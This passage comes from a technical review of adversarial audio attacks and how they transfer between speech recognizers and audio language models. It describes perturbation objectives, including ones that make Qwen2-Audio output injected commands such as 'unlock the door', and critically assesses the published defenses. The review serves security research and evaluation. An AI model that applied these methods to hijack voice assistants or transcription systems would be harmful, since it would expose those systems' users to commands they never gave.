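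Averaging over time may offer further protection. The heads for keywords, intent, speaker and emotion average the features of the whole recording before the linear layer. If the attack pushes the features one way at the start and the opposite way at the end, the two shifts partly cancel. The attack's objective doesn't penalize this, because it rewards distance at each moment regardless of direction.

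### Perfect scores on unaltered speech

Wu and colleagues report perfect scores for both systems on unaltered recordings in eight of the nine tasks, and about 98% accuracy in the ninth, working out who speaks when. These scores can't be typical. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the smaller wav2vec 2.0 recognized emotions with 63.43% accuracy and the smaller HuBERT with 64.92%. At 63.43%, the chance of getting all of 100 randomly chosen recordings right is about 2 in 10²⁰.

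Wu and colleagues write that they selected the recordings at random. They probably chose at random from the recordings that the system already handled correctly, though they don't mention doing so. If they did, the system made none of the reported errors before the attack.

This selection also makes the published accuracies under attack differ from those a user would see. If the emotion system labels 63.43% of recordings correctly before the attack, and 79.33% of those labels stay correct, its accuracy falls to about 50%. By the same calculation, intent accuracy falls from 92.35% to about 51%. The two systems therefore have similar accuracy under attack, although the published figures are 79.33% and 55.67%. The calculation assumes the smaller wav2vec 2.0 and ignores wrong answers that the attack happens to correct.

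For transcription, the selection probably makes the attack look weaker. A recording that the system transcribes without error is likely to be short or clear, and harder recordings might lose more words. For the same reason, noise would probably do more damage to ordinary recordings than it did in the control.

### Whether people could hear the attack

Wu and colleagues played listeners an original and an altered recording, then a copy of one of them, and asked which of the two the copy resembled more. Five listeners judged 36 pairs each and were right in 106 of 180 judgments (58.89%), compared with about 90 expected from guessing. If the judgments are independent, listeners who were guessing would do at least this well in about 1 of 100 such tests.

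So the perturbations were hard to hear, as Wu and colleagues conclude, but not inaudible. Their strength is harder to compare with that of other attacks because Wu and colleagues report a noise-to-signal ratio of around 0.7 without a unit. If this is a percentage, like the figures beside it, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 22 dB if the figure compares energies and about 43 dB if it compares amplitudes.

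### Audio language models and their encoders

Many newer systems feed an encoder's output to a large language model, which can transcribe a recording or answer questions about it. According to *Whisper-AuT* (2026), such audio language models typically rely on Whisper's encoder. Many systems are therefore built on one public encoder, as in SUPERB but on a larger scale.

Developers who start from Whisper's encoder may change its weights. Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, started the encoder of Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio from Whisper-large-v3 and added a layer that halves the number of feature vectors. They list the encoder's weights as trainable but don't report how much training changed them. The encoder of NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3 also started from Whisper-large-v3, according to *ChildVox* (2026). Qwen3-Omni, a later Alibaba model, shares no weights with Whisper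 because its developers trained the encoder from scratch on 20 million hours of audio, according to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025).

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, made Qwen2-Audio write commands of their choice. They synthesized a recording of each command and computed its features. They then searched for one perturbation that, when added to almost any speech, would make the encoder's output resemble those features. At each moment t, the attack compares the altered speech's feature vector Aₜ with the command's vector Bₜ, and it minimizes

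average over t of [1 − Aₜ·Bₜ / (‖Aₜ‖‖Bₜ‖)].

The expression is zero when the vectors point the same way at every moment. It adapts the objective that Wang and colleagues used to impersonate faces, applying it to a sequence of features and a single perturbation for all inputs. The search does not require access to the language model. It used about half the memory of an attack through the whole system and ran 3.7 times as fast.

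Ziv and colleagues made the perturbations using audiobook recordings and tested them on 1,000 recordings from each of three other datasets. They counted an attempt as successful if the output matched the command exactly, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. For "Hey Qwen", they also accepted common misspellings of the name.

| Test recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" |
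|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-quality speech in three accents | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% |
| Difficult audiobooks | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| One-second keywords | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% |
| Average of the three sets | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% |

Random noise within the same amplitude limit never produced a command. The attack's success rates are very high for targeted transcripts, which usually transfer poorly between recognizers. But this attack didn't have to transfer between models, because Ziv and colleagues computed it on Qwen2-Audio's own encoder, whose output goes to its language model. They call this encoder Whisper-large-v3, although Chu and colleagues copied Whisper's weights and then made the encoder trainable.

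Ziv and colleagues show that an attacker who has the deployed encoder doesn't need the language model. They don't show whether the attack survives further training of the encoder. Qwen2-Audio is their only target, and they don't report a test of same-checkpoint transfer, in which the perturbation is made on Whisper as OpenAI published it and the altered speech is then played to Qwen2-Audio. Their suggestion that the attack threatens many products with a shared public encoder is therefore still a guess.

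They also claim that the attack overcomes the model's safety training, but the experiment didn't test whether an assistant would act on a command such as "unlock the door" or refuse it. A model that writes that sentence because its encoder's output resembles it has made a transcription error.

### An attack on several encoders at once

Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, made perturbations on public encoders and tested them on other systems. A speech tokenizer turns audio into units that a language model can process. It usually consists of an encoder and a quantizer, which replaces each of the encoder's feature vectors with an entry from a fixed list. Zhang and colleagues also apply the term to encoders that pass on their features without a quantizer.

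Their attack, T-SemAttack, disturbs four sets of features together. Three come from the encoders of HuBERT, Whisper and S3Tokenizer, the last of which belongs to the speech synthesizer CosyVoice. The fourth is a conventional summary of the sound's frequencies. With fₖ for the k-th set, the attack solves

minimize 100 · Σₖ cos(fₖ(x), fₖ(x + δ)) + 0.001 · P(δ) + 0.1 · ‖δ‖,

where cos measures how similar the directions of two feature vectors are, averaged over time. P(δ) penalizes noise at frequencies and moments where the speech isn't loud enough to mask it. The attack targets the features before the quantizer because small changes to a feature vector usually leave its token unchanged, which gives the search program no gradient to follow.

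Zhang and colleagues tested nine recognizers, among them the HuBERT and Whisper models whose encoders they had attacked. These two don't measure transfer. Word error rates on a set of English audiobook recordings were as follows:

| System | Link to the attacked encoders | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-Large | Attacked directly | 2.7% | 156.9% |
| Whisper-Large | Attacked directly | 2.1% | 111.4% |
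| Qwen2-Audio | Encoder started from Whisper | 3.0% | 97.3% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | None stated | 2.2% | 63.6% |
| iFlytek | Unknown, commercial | 3.6% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | Unknown, commercial | 2.2% | 46.1% |
| Fun-ASR | None stated | 1.9% | 43.7% |
| FireRed-ASR | None stated | 2.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-ASR | None stated | 2.4% | 27.4% |
| Doubao | Unknown, commercial | 3.5% | 20.0% |

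The paper's average error rate across all nine recognizers is 61.3%, which falls to 40.6% without the two that the attack used as sources. Gaussian noise of similar energy gave the remaining seven an average of 3.6%, so most of the damage depends on the perturbation's design. The attack was weaker on some systems in Chinese, where Doubao's error rate reached only 6.3%.

Error rates exceed 100% because some transcripts are much longer than the speech. In one example, Whisper turned a ten-word sentence about a park into a much longer text that contained "have fun watching people?" three times. The result on Whisper may also depend on which models were used to make the attack. Zhang and colleagues included Whisper's own encoder, while *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports that perturbations made on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT recognizers didn't transfer to Whisper.

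Qwen2-Audio is the most interesting target here because its encoder started from Whisper's weights and then received further training. Its error rate of 97.28% is higher than any recognizer's outside the source set, as one would expect if the attack survived this training. The evidence is only suggestive, though. The attack also used two other encoders, and repeating it without Whisper would have shown how much the shared starting weights contributed to Qwen2-Audio's errors. Qwen2-Audio may also be easier to fool than an ordinary recognizer. On Chinese speech its error rate was 79.3%, slightly below the 81.3% of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, whose encoder is not public.

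A question-answering test showed no sign that shared weights matter. A language model scored four audio language models' answers to 100 questions about recordings. Under attack, the average score fell by 2.05 points for Qwen2-Audio and 1.94 for Audio Flamingo 3, both descended from Whisper. It fell by 2.50 for Qwen3-Omni, whose encoder shares no weights with Whisper, and by 1.92 for Gemini. Zhang and colleagues report no scores with random noise, so part of each drop may be due to poorer sound quality.

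CosyVoice, which reads text aloud in a voice copied from a sample, is a closer match because S3Tokenizer comes from it. When Zhang and colleagues altered the sample, the word error rate of the synthesized speech rose from 4.6% to 52.5%. In its successor, CosyVoice 2, the rate rose to 33.4%. But the largest increase, to 122.7%, was in another synthesizer, Step-Audio-TTS, so the shared tokenizer doesn't fully explain the ranking. All three also copied the speaker's voice much less accurately, so Zhang and colleagues suggest the attack could be used to protect people from voice cloning.

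### Why the attack spreads, and how loud it is

Zhang and colleagues suggest that different encoders are sensitive to the same changes in the sound. To test this, they extracted the direction that the encoders' gradients had most in common and used it to attack 30 recordings. HuBERT's word error rate was 155.0% with the shared direction alone, 191.6% with the full attack, and 26.4% with what remained after removing the shared part. This supports the idea only in part, because HuBERT's own gradients had helped to define the shared direction. A recognizer outside the source set would have been a better test.

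In a more convincing control, Zhang and colleagues shifted the perturbation in time relative to the speech without changing how it sounded, and HuBERT's error rate dropped from 192.8% to 13.9%. The perturbation works because it fits the words being spoken at each moment.

The share of tokens changed is a poor measure of the damage. The attack changed 99.88% of S3Tokenizer's tokens, while Gaussian noise of the same energy changed 56.12%. Yet this kind of noise did little harm to most recognizers. The size of the feature change can also mislead. Whisper's transcripts became useless even though its final features kept a cosine similarity of 0.854 to the originals (1 means the same direction).

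These results required clearly audible noise. The SNR on the audiobook recordings was 16.3 dB, which means about 23 times as much noise energy as at the 30 dB that Olivier and colleagues report. Twenty volunteers rated the sound quality 3.01 out of 5, but rated the match between the spoken words and the original 4.32. Zhang and colleagues compare the noise to that of a café or a street and claim only that the speech remains usable. Louder perturbations may therefore explain part of the gap between their transfer rates and those of Wu and colleagues.

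Cleaning the audio helped more than the paper acknowledges. On a set of English recordings with several speakers, the attack gave VibeVoice-ASR a word error rate of 103.9%. Two ordinary denoisers reduced this to about 43% and 38%. AudioPure, which adds noise and then removes it with a generative model, reduced it to 21.6%. That is still far too high for a useful transcript, but a large improvement for a defense that doesn't require changing the recognizer.

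### The hardened tokenizer

Zhang and colleagues also built a tokenizer, ROSETok, meant to keep its features stable when the input changes. In the first stage of training, it receives noisy speech and learns to reconstruct the clean version and to match the features that a frozen Whisper encoder computes from the clean speech. The second stage repeats this with 2,000 recordings altered by T-SemAttack.

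To compare tokenizers, they connected each one to a small language model with 135 million weights and trained that model, using only clean speech, to recognize the intent of spoken commands. The scores below are out of 100. StableToken is an earlier tokenizer designed to withstand noise.

| Tokenizer | Clean speech | Gaussian noise | T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XY-Tokenizer | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
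| StableToken | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok, first stage | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, both stages | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

StableToken's results show that resistance to random noise is a poor predictor of resistance to an attack. ROSETok did much better under attack, with a small loss of clean accuracy. Its score of 62.4 after the first stage is the fairer estimate of how it would handle an unfamiliar attack, because the second stage trained it on examples made with the same method as the test. The second stage also lowered its score under Gaussian noise by 3.6 points.

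The attacker in this test didn't have ROSETok. The perturbations came from the same source encoders as before, although one of these, Whisper, had served as the model for ROSETok's features. If developers adopted a public version of ROSETok, attackers could also download it and compute perturbations on its encoder, as Wu and colleagues did with wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Zhang and colleagues warn that ROSETok is not a complete defense, but they report no attack of this kind. They also didn't test ROSETok in any of the recognizers or large audio language models they had attacked, so its benefit there is unknown.

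## Speech: making recognizers output chosen text

Most of the transferred attacks on speech recognizers described so far only had to make the transcript wrong. Making a voice assistant act on "open the door" is harder, because the recognizer must output those exact words. Until 2022, the largest experiments suggested that such attacks worked only on the model used to make the perturbation.

### Commands that didn't transfer between copies of DeepSpeech

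Abdullah and colleagues ran those experiments for their 2020 survey. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same audiobook recordings, each from a different random seed, to a word error rate of about 8%. They picked 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and altered them until one copy transcribed them as one of 11 commands, such as "transfer money to my account". Some perturbations were quiet and only just worked, while others were louder and made that copy very confident. None of the altered recordings made another copy transcribe the command, or even rank it among its ten most likely transcripts.

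That attack tends to stop at the source model's decision boundary, so they repeated the test with projected gradient descent and kept only examples that the source model transcribed with more than 90% confidence. Again, none transferred. The survey reports a total of 239,968 examples, but this leaves out 64,293 for "open the door", so the total appears to be above 300,000.

The result was different when the target was close to the correct transcript. For each recording, Abdullah and colleagues targeted the transcript that the model ranked second, which might be "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". The other copies then output the target text for 6.5% of the quieter examples and 40% of the louder ones. With the third most likely transcript as the target, the rates were 3.0% and 31%. Some of these successes may owe little to the attack. Copies trained on the same data probably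 share many second-ranked transcripts, so random noise might sometimes produce the same text.

The survey attributes the failures to randomness in GPU computation. This randomness explains why even copies trained from the same seed differ, but not why the differences make the attack fail. Image classifiers trained from different seeds also differ, yet untargeted attacks transferred well between them.

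A second survey, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), argues instead that the attacks' perturbations were too specific to DeepSpeech. It points to an earlier attack, CommanderSong, which hides commands in music and allows for random noise while searching for a perturbation. CommanderSong's examples transferred from a public recognizer built with Kaldi, an older speech toolkit, to the commercial recognizer iFlytek. In the survey's own test, which used more robust perturbations, 5 of 10 commands transferred to other recognizers. Ten commands are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that chosen text can transfer.

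Abdullah and colleagues interpret the CommanderSong result differently. The examples failed on DeepSpeech, and the researchers suspect that iFlytek's recognizer was a fine-tuned version of the Kaldi model used to make them. If so, the examples transferred between models that share a checkpoint. The researchers warn that attacks might transfer from a pre-trained model to its fine-tuned version because fine-tuning may not move the decision boundaries much.

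### Why long outputs are hard to control

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the cause of the failures by changing one part of a recognizer at a time. On DeepSpeech, the transfer rate stayed at zero whatever they changed, so they built a very small recognizer, with about 250,000 weights, that transcribed a single spoken digit from one to nine.

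They trained five copies with identical settings, made targeted examples on each copy and tested them on the other four. They set no limit on the loudness of the perturbation and kept only examples that the source model transcribed with more than 99% confidence. Under these conditions, which favor transfer, 42% of the examples transferred. The table shows the transfer rate after each change to this setup.

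| Change to the small recognizer | Targeted examples that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a letter for each slice | 99% |
| Convolutional layer instead of a recurrent one | 88% |
| Learned first layers instead of a fixed summary of sound frequencies | 60% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| Pictures of digits instead of recordings | 19% |
| Four digits in a row instead of one | 4% |

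The four-digit result is close to what would happen if each digit transferred independently. At 42% per digit, all four would transfer 0.42⁴ = 3.1% of the time. At the same rate per word, an eight-word sentence would transfer about once in a thousand attempts. Each extra word is another chance to fail, which is enough to explain why longer phrases transfer less often.

Almost every example transferred when the recognizer only had to choose among nine labels, probably for a similar reason. The unmodified recognizer assigns a letter to every short slice of audio and then merges the letters, so a perturbation has to produce the right letter in many slices even for one word.

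The result for pictures is less informative than it looks, because Abdullah and colleagues separated neighboring pixels when they unrolled each picture into one long row of numbers for the speech recognizer. When they tested ordinary image classifiers of about the same size, every targeted example transferred.

They conclude that real recognizers will probably remain resistant to this kind of attack, because accurate recognition requires a large vocabulary and long outputs. They also trained full-size recognizers without recurrent layers, and no adversarial examples transferred between those either. But they trained all of these recognizers from scratch on labeled speech, so the results are weak evidence about recognizers built from a pre-trained model.

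### Chosen sentences on self-supervised recognizers

Abdullah also co-wrote *Watch What You Pretrain For*, which reached nearly the opposite conclusion for recognizers with self-supervised pre-training. In it, Olivier and colleagues made targeted perturbations that transferred between such recognizers at an SNR of 30 dB.

They applied the targeted objective given earlier to two source models at once, recognizers built on the large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of wav2vec 2.0 will probably fail on HuBERT, so the search favors perturbations that work on both.

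They also left dropout on in the source models while computing the perturbation. Dropout, which normally runs only during training, disables different parts of the source model at each step, so the perturbation can't depend on a few exact weights.

The attacker used a third recognizer, built on another self-supervised model called Data2Vec, to decide when to stop optimizing the perturbation. Over thousands of steps, a perturbation can keep improving on the two source models while getting worse on all others. The attacker can detect this by testing the perturbation on a model not used to compute the gradients, much as developers use held-out data to decide when to stop training. Because the Data2Vec results influence which perturbation the attacker keeps, success on that recognizer isn't an independent test of transfer.

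Olivier and colleagues altered 85 recordings in this way and tested them on recognizers that had played no part in the attack:

| Unseen target recognizers | Targeted rate |
|---|---|
| Six with self-supervised pre-training on the same kind of audiobook recordings | 50.4% to 80.9% |
| Two with self-supervised pre-training on other recordings | 19.7% and 21.7% |
| Four without self-supervised pre-training | 5.9% to 7.5% |

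With 85 recordings, each rate has a margin of error of up to about 11 percentage points, which is small compared to the gaps between the groups.

These figures can't be compared directly with the zero for DeepSpeech, because the targeted rate counts correct words even when the full sentence is wrong. If errors were independent, a target that output 80.9% of the attacker's words would output a complete eight-word sentence only 18% of the time, and one that output 50.4% would do so 0.4% of the time. Errors probably cluster in the recordings where the attack fails, which would make complete sentences more common. Even so, matching most of an arbitrary sentence is a much stronger result than the one between copies of DeepSpeech, where the attacker's command wasn't among the ten most likely transcripts.

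The rates for the four recognizers without self-supervised pre-training may not reflect any targeted transfer. Two unrelated English sentences often share a word such as "the", and the formula for the targeted rate replaces negative scores with zero, so the average would be above zero even without transfer.

The perturbations still did these four recognizers a lot of harm. Their untargeted rates were between 63% and 91%, so most of the words they wrote were wrong, even though the attacker's chosen text rarely appeared. Some of these errors are mistakes the recognizers would have made without an attack. A builder who also cares about accurate transcripts would be mistaken to conclude from the targeted rates of 5.9% to 7.5% that such a recognizer is safe.

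*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) uses the same 30 dB level to test a defense for speech classifiers. Because people may still notice noise at that level, the paper also includes an attack whose noise is shaped to be harder for people to hear.

### How much of this is due to self-supervision

In the last revision of their paper, from September 2022, Olivier and colleagues call self-supervised learning the main cause of the transfer, based on an ablation study comparing models trained in different ways. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations Between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2023), the workshop version, calls it "a major cause", a weaker claim that fits the evidence better.

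The two recognizers pre-trained on other recordings were much harder to fool than the six pre-trained on audiobooks, though apparently easier than the four without self-supervised pre-training. This suggests that self-supervision alone doesn't make a recognizer as easy to fool as those six, and that similar pre-training data matters a great deal. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because recognizers from different laboratories can also differ in size, in the labeled speech used for fine-tuning and in overall accuracy.

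The size and quality of the source model also complicate comparisons between pairs of models. A small recognizer fine-tuned on little labeled speech may produce weak attacks regardless of its pre-training. If its attacks fail against a large target, the cause could be the different pre-trained checkpoint, the difference in size or the source's poor quality.

### Recognizers built from the same checkpoint

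Olivier and colleagues also report results for pairs of recognizers built from the same pre-trained weights, although they don't regard these as true transfer. One source was the smaller wav2vec 2.0, called Base, fine-tuned on 10 hours of labeled speech. These were the targeted rates of perturbations made on it:

| Target recognizer | Targeted rate |
|---|---|
| The same Base checkpoint, fine-tuned on 960 hours | 64.1% |
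| A Large model from another checkpoint | 13.5% |
| A second Large model from another checkpoint | 5.7% |

The paper's caption labels the rows as source models, but the sources are in the columns. The last two rates are below the 15 to 20% that character-based rates reach by chance, so they are presumably word-based.

The 64.1% is striking because one recognizer was fine-tuned on 96 times as much labeled speech as the other, and the extra training didn't remove the weakness they shared. This supports the guess that Abdullah and colleagues made in 2020 about pre-trained models and their fine-tuned versions.

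The contrast with the two Large models exaggerates the effect of the checkpoint. The first pair shares a model size as well as starting weights, and the 10-hour recognizer was a weak source for attacking any other model. In the main experiment, perturbations made on two Large models reached 80.9% on a recognizer they had never been tested on, so different pre-trained weights alone don't prevent an attack from producing a chosen sentence. A clearer comparison would use a well-trained Base source against two Base targets, one built from the same checkpoint as the source and one from a second pre-training run on the same recordings.

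The evidence on untargeted attacks is newer and broader. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned four public models (two versions of Whisper, the large wav2vec 2.0, and the multilingual MMS-1B) into recognizers for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Perturbations made on the public models, at an SNR of at least 27 dB, raised the fine-tuned recognizers' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. They say the attack still worked after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

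Inserted words may have inflated the 92.6% figure. Random noise is unlikely to explain much of the increase, because seven recognizers had an average error rate of 3.6% under louder noise in the tests of T-SemAttack. But those recognizers were transcribing English, and the fine-tuned ones may be more sensitive to noise.

### How an attack survives fine-tuning

Nafez and colleagues give a first-order analysis of what an attack on the public model does to a fine-tuned one. Let g_b be the gradient of the public model's loss with respect to the recording, and g_t the same for the target. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss rises by about

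g_t · δ.

The attacker knows only g_b. If no number in the recording may change by more than ε, the best single step against the public model is δ = ε · sign(g_b), which raises the target's loss by

ε · (g_t · sign(g_b)).

Suppose a recording consists of only two numbers and the public model's gradient is g_b = (3, −1). The attacker adds (ε, −ε). If fine-tuning has changed the gradient to g_t = (2, 1), this raises the target's loss by 2ε − ε = ε, whereas an attacker with the target's own weights would add (ε, ε) and raise it by 3ε. If fine-tuning has instead produced g_t = (2, −1), the attack made on the public model raises the loss by 3ε, as much as a direct attack would. In this approximation, the attack made on the public model is weaker than a direct attack only if fine-tuning reverses the signs of some of the gradient's entries, and reversals weaken it most where the target's entries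 are large.

This is only a rough guide, because real attacks take many steps and aren't limited to tiny changes. It also concerns the loss on the correct transcript. For an attack to produce a chosen sentence, the gradients of the loss on that sentence would also have to agree, and keep agreeing until the recognizer output every word.

Nafez and colleagues use this analysis in their proposed defense, TransferBreaker. Standard adversarial training makes new adversarial examples against the recognizer as it changes. TransferBreaker instead adds examples made on the fixed public model, which an outside attacker would use. This focuses training on the directions that matter for transfer but ignores others.

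A second term in the training objective penalizes the squared distance

‖h_b(x) − h_t(x + δ)‖²,

where h_b(x) stands for the public model's internal features for the clean recording, and h_t(x + δ) for the target's features for the altered one. Minimizing it teaches the recognizer to produce nearly the same features with and without the perturbation.

These two parts offered little protection against an attacker who knew the defense, trained a sibling with it and attacked that sibling. Nafez and colleagues therefore added examples computed from a mixture of the public model's and the target's gradients. These examples improved protection against attacks made on siblings but weakened it against attacks made directly on the public model. The penalty on features restored only part of the lost protection.

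With all parts of the defense combined, the average word error rate under attacks made on the public model fell from 92.6% to 27.8%, still well above the undefended recognizers' 16.4% on clean speech. The threat model covers only untargeted attacks, so the attack and defense results don't show how easily someone could make a fine-tuned Polish recognizer output a chosen sentence.

### Shared features as an explanation

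Olivier and colleagues propose an explanation for why self-supervised recognizers are vulnerable to chosen text. It builds on an idea from research on images, that adversarial perturbations contain real patterns from the data which models use but people don't notice. Their argument has four steps:

1. A perturbation made on one model works on another if both models rely on the patterns it contains.
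2. A more precise target requires more of these patterns, so the two models must have more of them in common.
3. Self-supervised pre-training leads different models to learn largely the same patterns, because predicting hidden parts of speech requires a broad range of them. Training on transcripts alone lets each model settle for whichever patterns are sufficient.
4. Self-supervised recognizers therefore have enough in common for a whole sentence to transfer, while recognizers trained from scratch don't.

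They ran two tests of the claim about precise targets, the first on image classifiers. In an ordinary targeted attack, the attacker picks the class the model should rank first. In a ranked attack, the attacker also picks the second class, the third and so on. With ten classes, there are ten possible targets for first place, 90 for the first two places and 720 for the first three. Attacks transferred less often as the attacker fixed more of the ranking.

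The second test used a less precise speech target. The attack only had to put the word "But" in front of the transcript instead of replacing all of it. This worked 18% of the time, averaged over 20 pairs of source and target recognizers. That is too low for a dependable attack, but much better than the result for whole commands, which never transferred between copies of DeepSpeech. Together with the near misses on DeepSpeech and the drop from 42% to 4% for four digits, this result gives good support to the claim that precise targets transfer less.

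We would expect the same results even if shared patterns played no role in transfer. If the perturbation can fail separately at each word, or at each place in a ranking, longer targets will transfer less often whatever the models have learned. To favor the shared-pattern explanation over this simpler one, an experiment would have to measure how many patterns two models share and show that this number predicts how often chosen text transfers between them.

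The claim about self-supervision is the least tested part of the argument. Both experiments varied the target but not the pre-training, so neither tests whether self-supervised models share more patterns than others. The lower rates on the two recognizers pre-trained on other recordings could mean that the shared patterns come largely from the data, but they could equally mean that those two recognizers are harder to attack. The untargeted attacks on frozen encoders show that wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT share some weaknesses, but those attacks caused few word errors after transfer.

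Overlap also can't fully explain transfer, because overlap is the same in both directions and transfer isn't. *Hearing the Unspoken* trained a network to generate untargeted perturbations against one recognizer and tested it on the other. Perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 produced an average word error rate of 11.3% on HuBERT, while those made for HuBERT produced an average of 8.4% on wav2vec 2.0. The averages cover 12 settings of the attack, with individual rates from 3.85% to 19.05%. The paper suggests that because HuBERT is pre-trained to predict cluster labels, perturbations made for it exploit the particular shape of its features and so work less well on other models.

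These error rates are also low for an untargeted attack between two such closely related encoders. The paper takes them as evidence that recognizers of this family share vulnerabilities, but such recognizers get a few percent of words wrong even without an attack, so in the weakest settings the attack can have added few errors. The results probably differ from those of 2022 because Olivier and colleagues optimized a separate perturbation for each recording over 10,000 steps on two source models, while a generator has to learn a general method from a single source.

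Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) build the idea of shared features into the attack. In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, they align perturbations with low-level acoustic features taken from speech representation models, so that the perturbations fit less closely to one recognizer. Almost any recognizer needs such features, self-supervised or not, so success with this method would support the first step of the argument more than the claim about self-supervision.

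### Louder attacks on many recognizers

Several recent studies of transfer no longer ask for chosen text. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), the attacker has a public recognizer and wants a high error rate on a private one. Instead of adding noise to the recording, the attack changes its features and turns them back into sound:

x_adv = V(E(x) + δ),

where E is a frozen self-supervised encoder and V is a vocoder, a network that produces audio from features. The attacker needs the result to sound like the original speech, but any wrong transcript will do.

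The highest success rates for chosen text come from Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. Their attack, ZQ-Attack, makes the perturbation without querying the target. They report 100% success on 16 open-source recognizers, four online services and two commercial voice-controlled devices. They report about 30% for TransAudio, an earlier attack without queries that could change only individual words of the original transcript.

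ZQ-Attack starts from a synthetic voice speaking the command, rather than from silence or random noise. It mixes this voice into the recording, searching for the lowest volume at which the mixture still works on all the source models. It then adjusts the sound on one source model at a time, shuffling their order each round and using information from the models it has already visited. The source models include both convolutional and Transformer recognizers, so that the perturbation suits more than one design.

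The noise is much louder than in the 2022 experiment:

| Targets of ZQ-Attack | Average SNR | Noise energy relative to 30 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Four online services | 21.91 dB | 6 times |
| 16 open-source recognizers | 19.67 dB | 11 times |
| Two devices, played through a loudspeaker | 15.77 dB | 26 times |

The starting point matters even more than the loudness. If a recognizer receives a faint voice saying "open the door" and writes "open the door", it has, in a sense, transcribed the recording correctly. The attack may still be useful to someone who wants to issue commands that people nearby don't notice. But to show how much of its success comes from transferred weaknesses, one would have to mix in the same faint voice at the same SNR without optimization and count how often the targets write the command.

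Olivier and colleagues searched for quiet noise that makes a recognizer write words nobody spoke, while Fang and colleagues gave their targets a recording that contained the words. Fang and colleagues' 100% rate therefore doesn't contradict the low targeted rates that Olivier and colleagues found on recognizers without self-supervised pre-training. Because several source models of different designs were used, we also can't tell from these rates whether a shared checkpoint, similar pre-training or neither was responsible.

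## Speech: transfer to recognizers of a different design

An attacker who has a public speech model may not know whether the private recognizer is a CTC model or an encoder-decoder model such as Whisper. Two studies from June 2026 tested transfer between these designs. In one, noise made on CTC recognizers had almost no effect on Whisper. In the other, speech altered using Whisper gave CTC recognizers word error rates of about 40%.

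### How Whisper writes a transcript

When a CTC recognizer labels a slice of audio, the encoder's features carry information from the whole recording, but the output layer doesn't consider which letters it has picked for other slices. Whisper's decoder does take its earlier output into account. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, write the probability of a transcript y as

P(y | x, T) = ∏ₘ P(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, x, T),

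where x is the recording, yₘ is the m-th token and T is the task. Whisper can transcribe speech or translate it into English, and a special token in the decoder's input tells it which to do.

Whisper's decoder predicts each token partly from the earlier ones, which can offset the effect of a perturbation. Suppose someone says "the dog chased the cat", and a perturbation makes the sound of the last word match "cap" three times as well as "cat". After "the dog chased the", "cat" might be 20 times as likely as "cap". Dividing 20 by 3 leaves "cat" ahead by almost seven to one. Whisper doesn't compute these factors separately, but its decoder can have a similar effect. Context can also spread an error, because each wrong token becomes part of the input for the next one.

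Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT take the raw waveform as input, while Whisper takes a log-mel spectrogram, a table of the sound's energy in each frequency band at each moment. The spectrogram leaves out some detail of the waveform, so a perturbation that relies on this detail may have little effect on Whisper. Whisper was also trained on about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech in many languages, which probably made it more tolerant of noise.

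### Noise guided by a forecast of the next words

The attack in *Hearing the Unspoken* disrupts live speech, so it has to produce noise for words the speaker hasn't said yet. The attacker records the first one to four seconds of an utterance and transcribes them with the source recognizer. The language model Llama 3 8B then adds up to 15 likely next tokens. A small generator network uses this text and the recording to produce three seconds of noise at an SNR of 20 dB. The generator is trained to maximize the source recognizer's CTC loss.

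On wav2vec 2.0, the attack raised the word error rate from about 2% to 35.63% in its best setting. In that setting, the noise began as soon as the attacker stopped listening. The paper also tested delays of half a second and one second. Averaged over the four listening times, the word error rates were:

| Delay before the noise | Generator with text | Generator without text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 15.6% |
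| 0.5 seconds | 19.2% | 17.1% |
| 1 second | 17.0% | 14.2% |

The text helped a lot without a delay and only slightly with one. Producing the noise took 0.6 seconds on average, so the results with a delay are more realistic.

It's also doubtful that the attack works by knowing what the speaker will say. Replacing the forecast with the recognizer's own transcript of the upcoming words lowered the average without a delay from 27.9% to 17.9%. If correct words help less than guessed ones, the text must help in some other way. Training the generator with unrelated text would show whether the forecast matters at all.

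### Almost no effect on Whisper

The researchers then tested Whisper-small on the altered recordings and on recordings altered by three other attacks. The first used the same generator with HuBERT as the source, the second used the transcript of the coming words, and the third, a universal attack, added the same perturbation to every recording. The table gives average word error rates over 12 combinations of listening time and delay.

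| Attack | On its source | On the other CTC recognizer | On Whisper-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 2% | about 2% | about 4% |
| Forecast, made on wav2vec 2.0 | 21.4% | 11.3% | 4.37% |
| Forecast, made on HuBERT | 19.2% | 8.4% | 4.39% |
| Coming words, made on wav2vec 2.0 | 17.4% | not reported | 4.47% |
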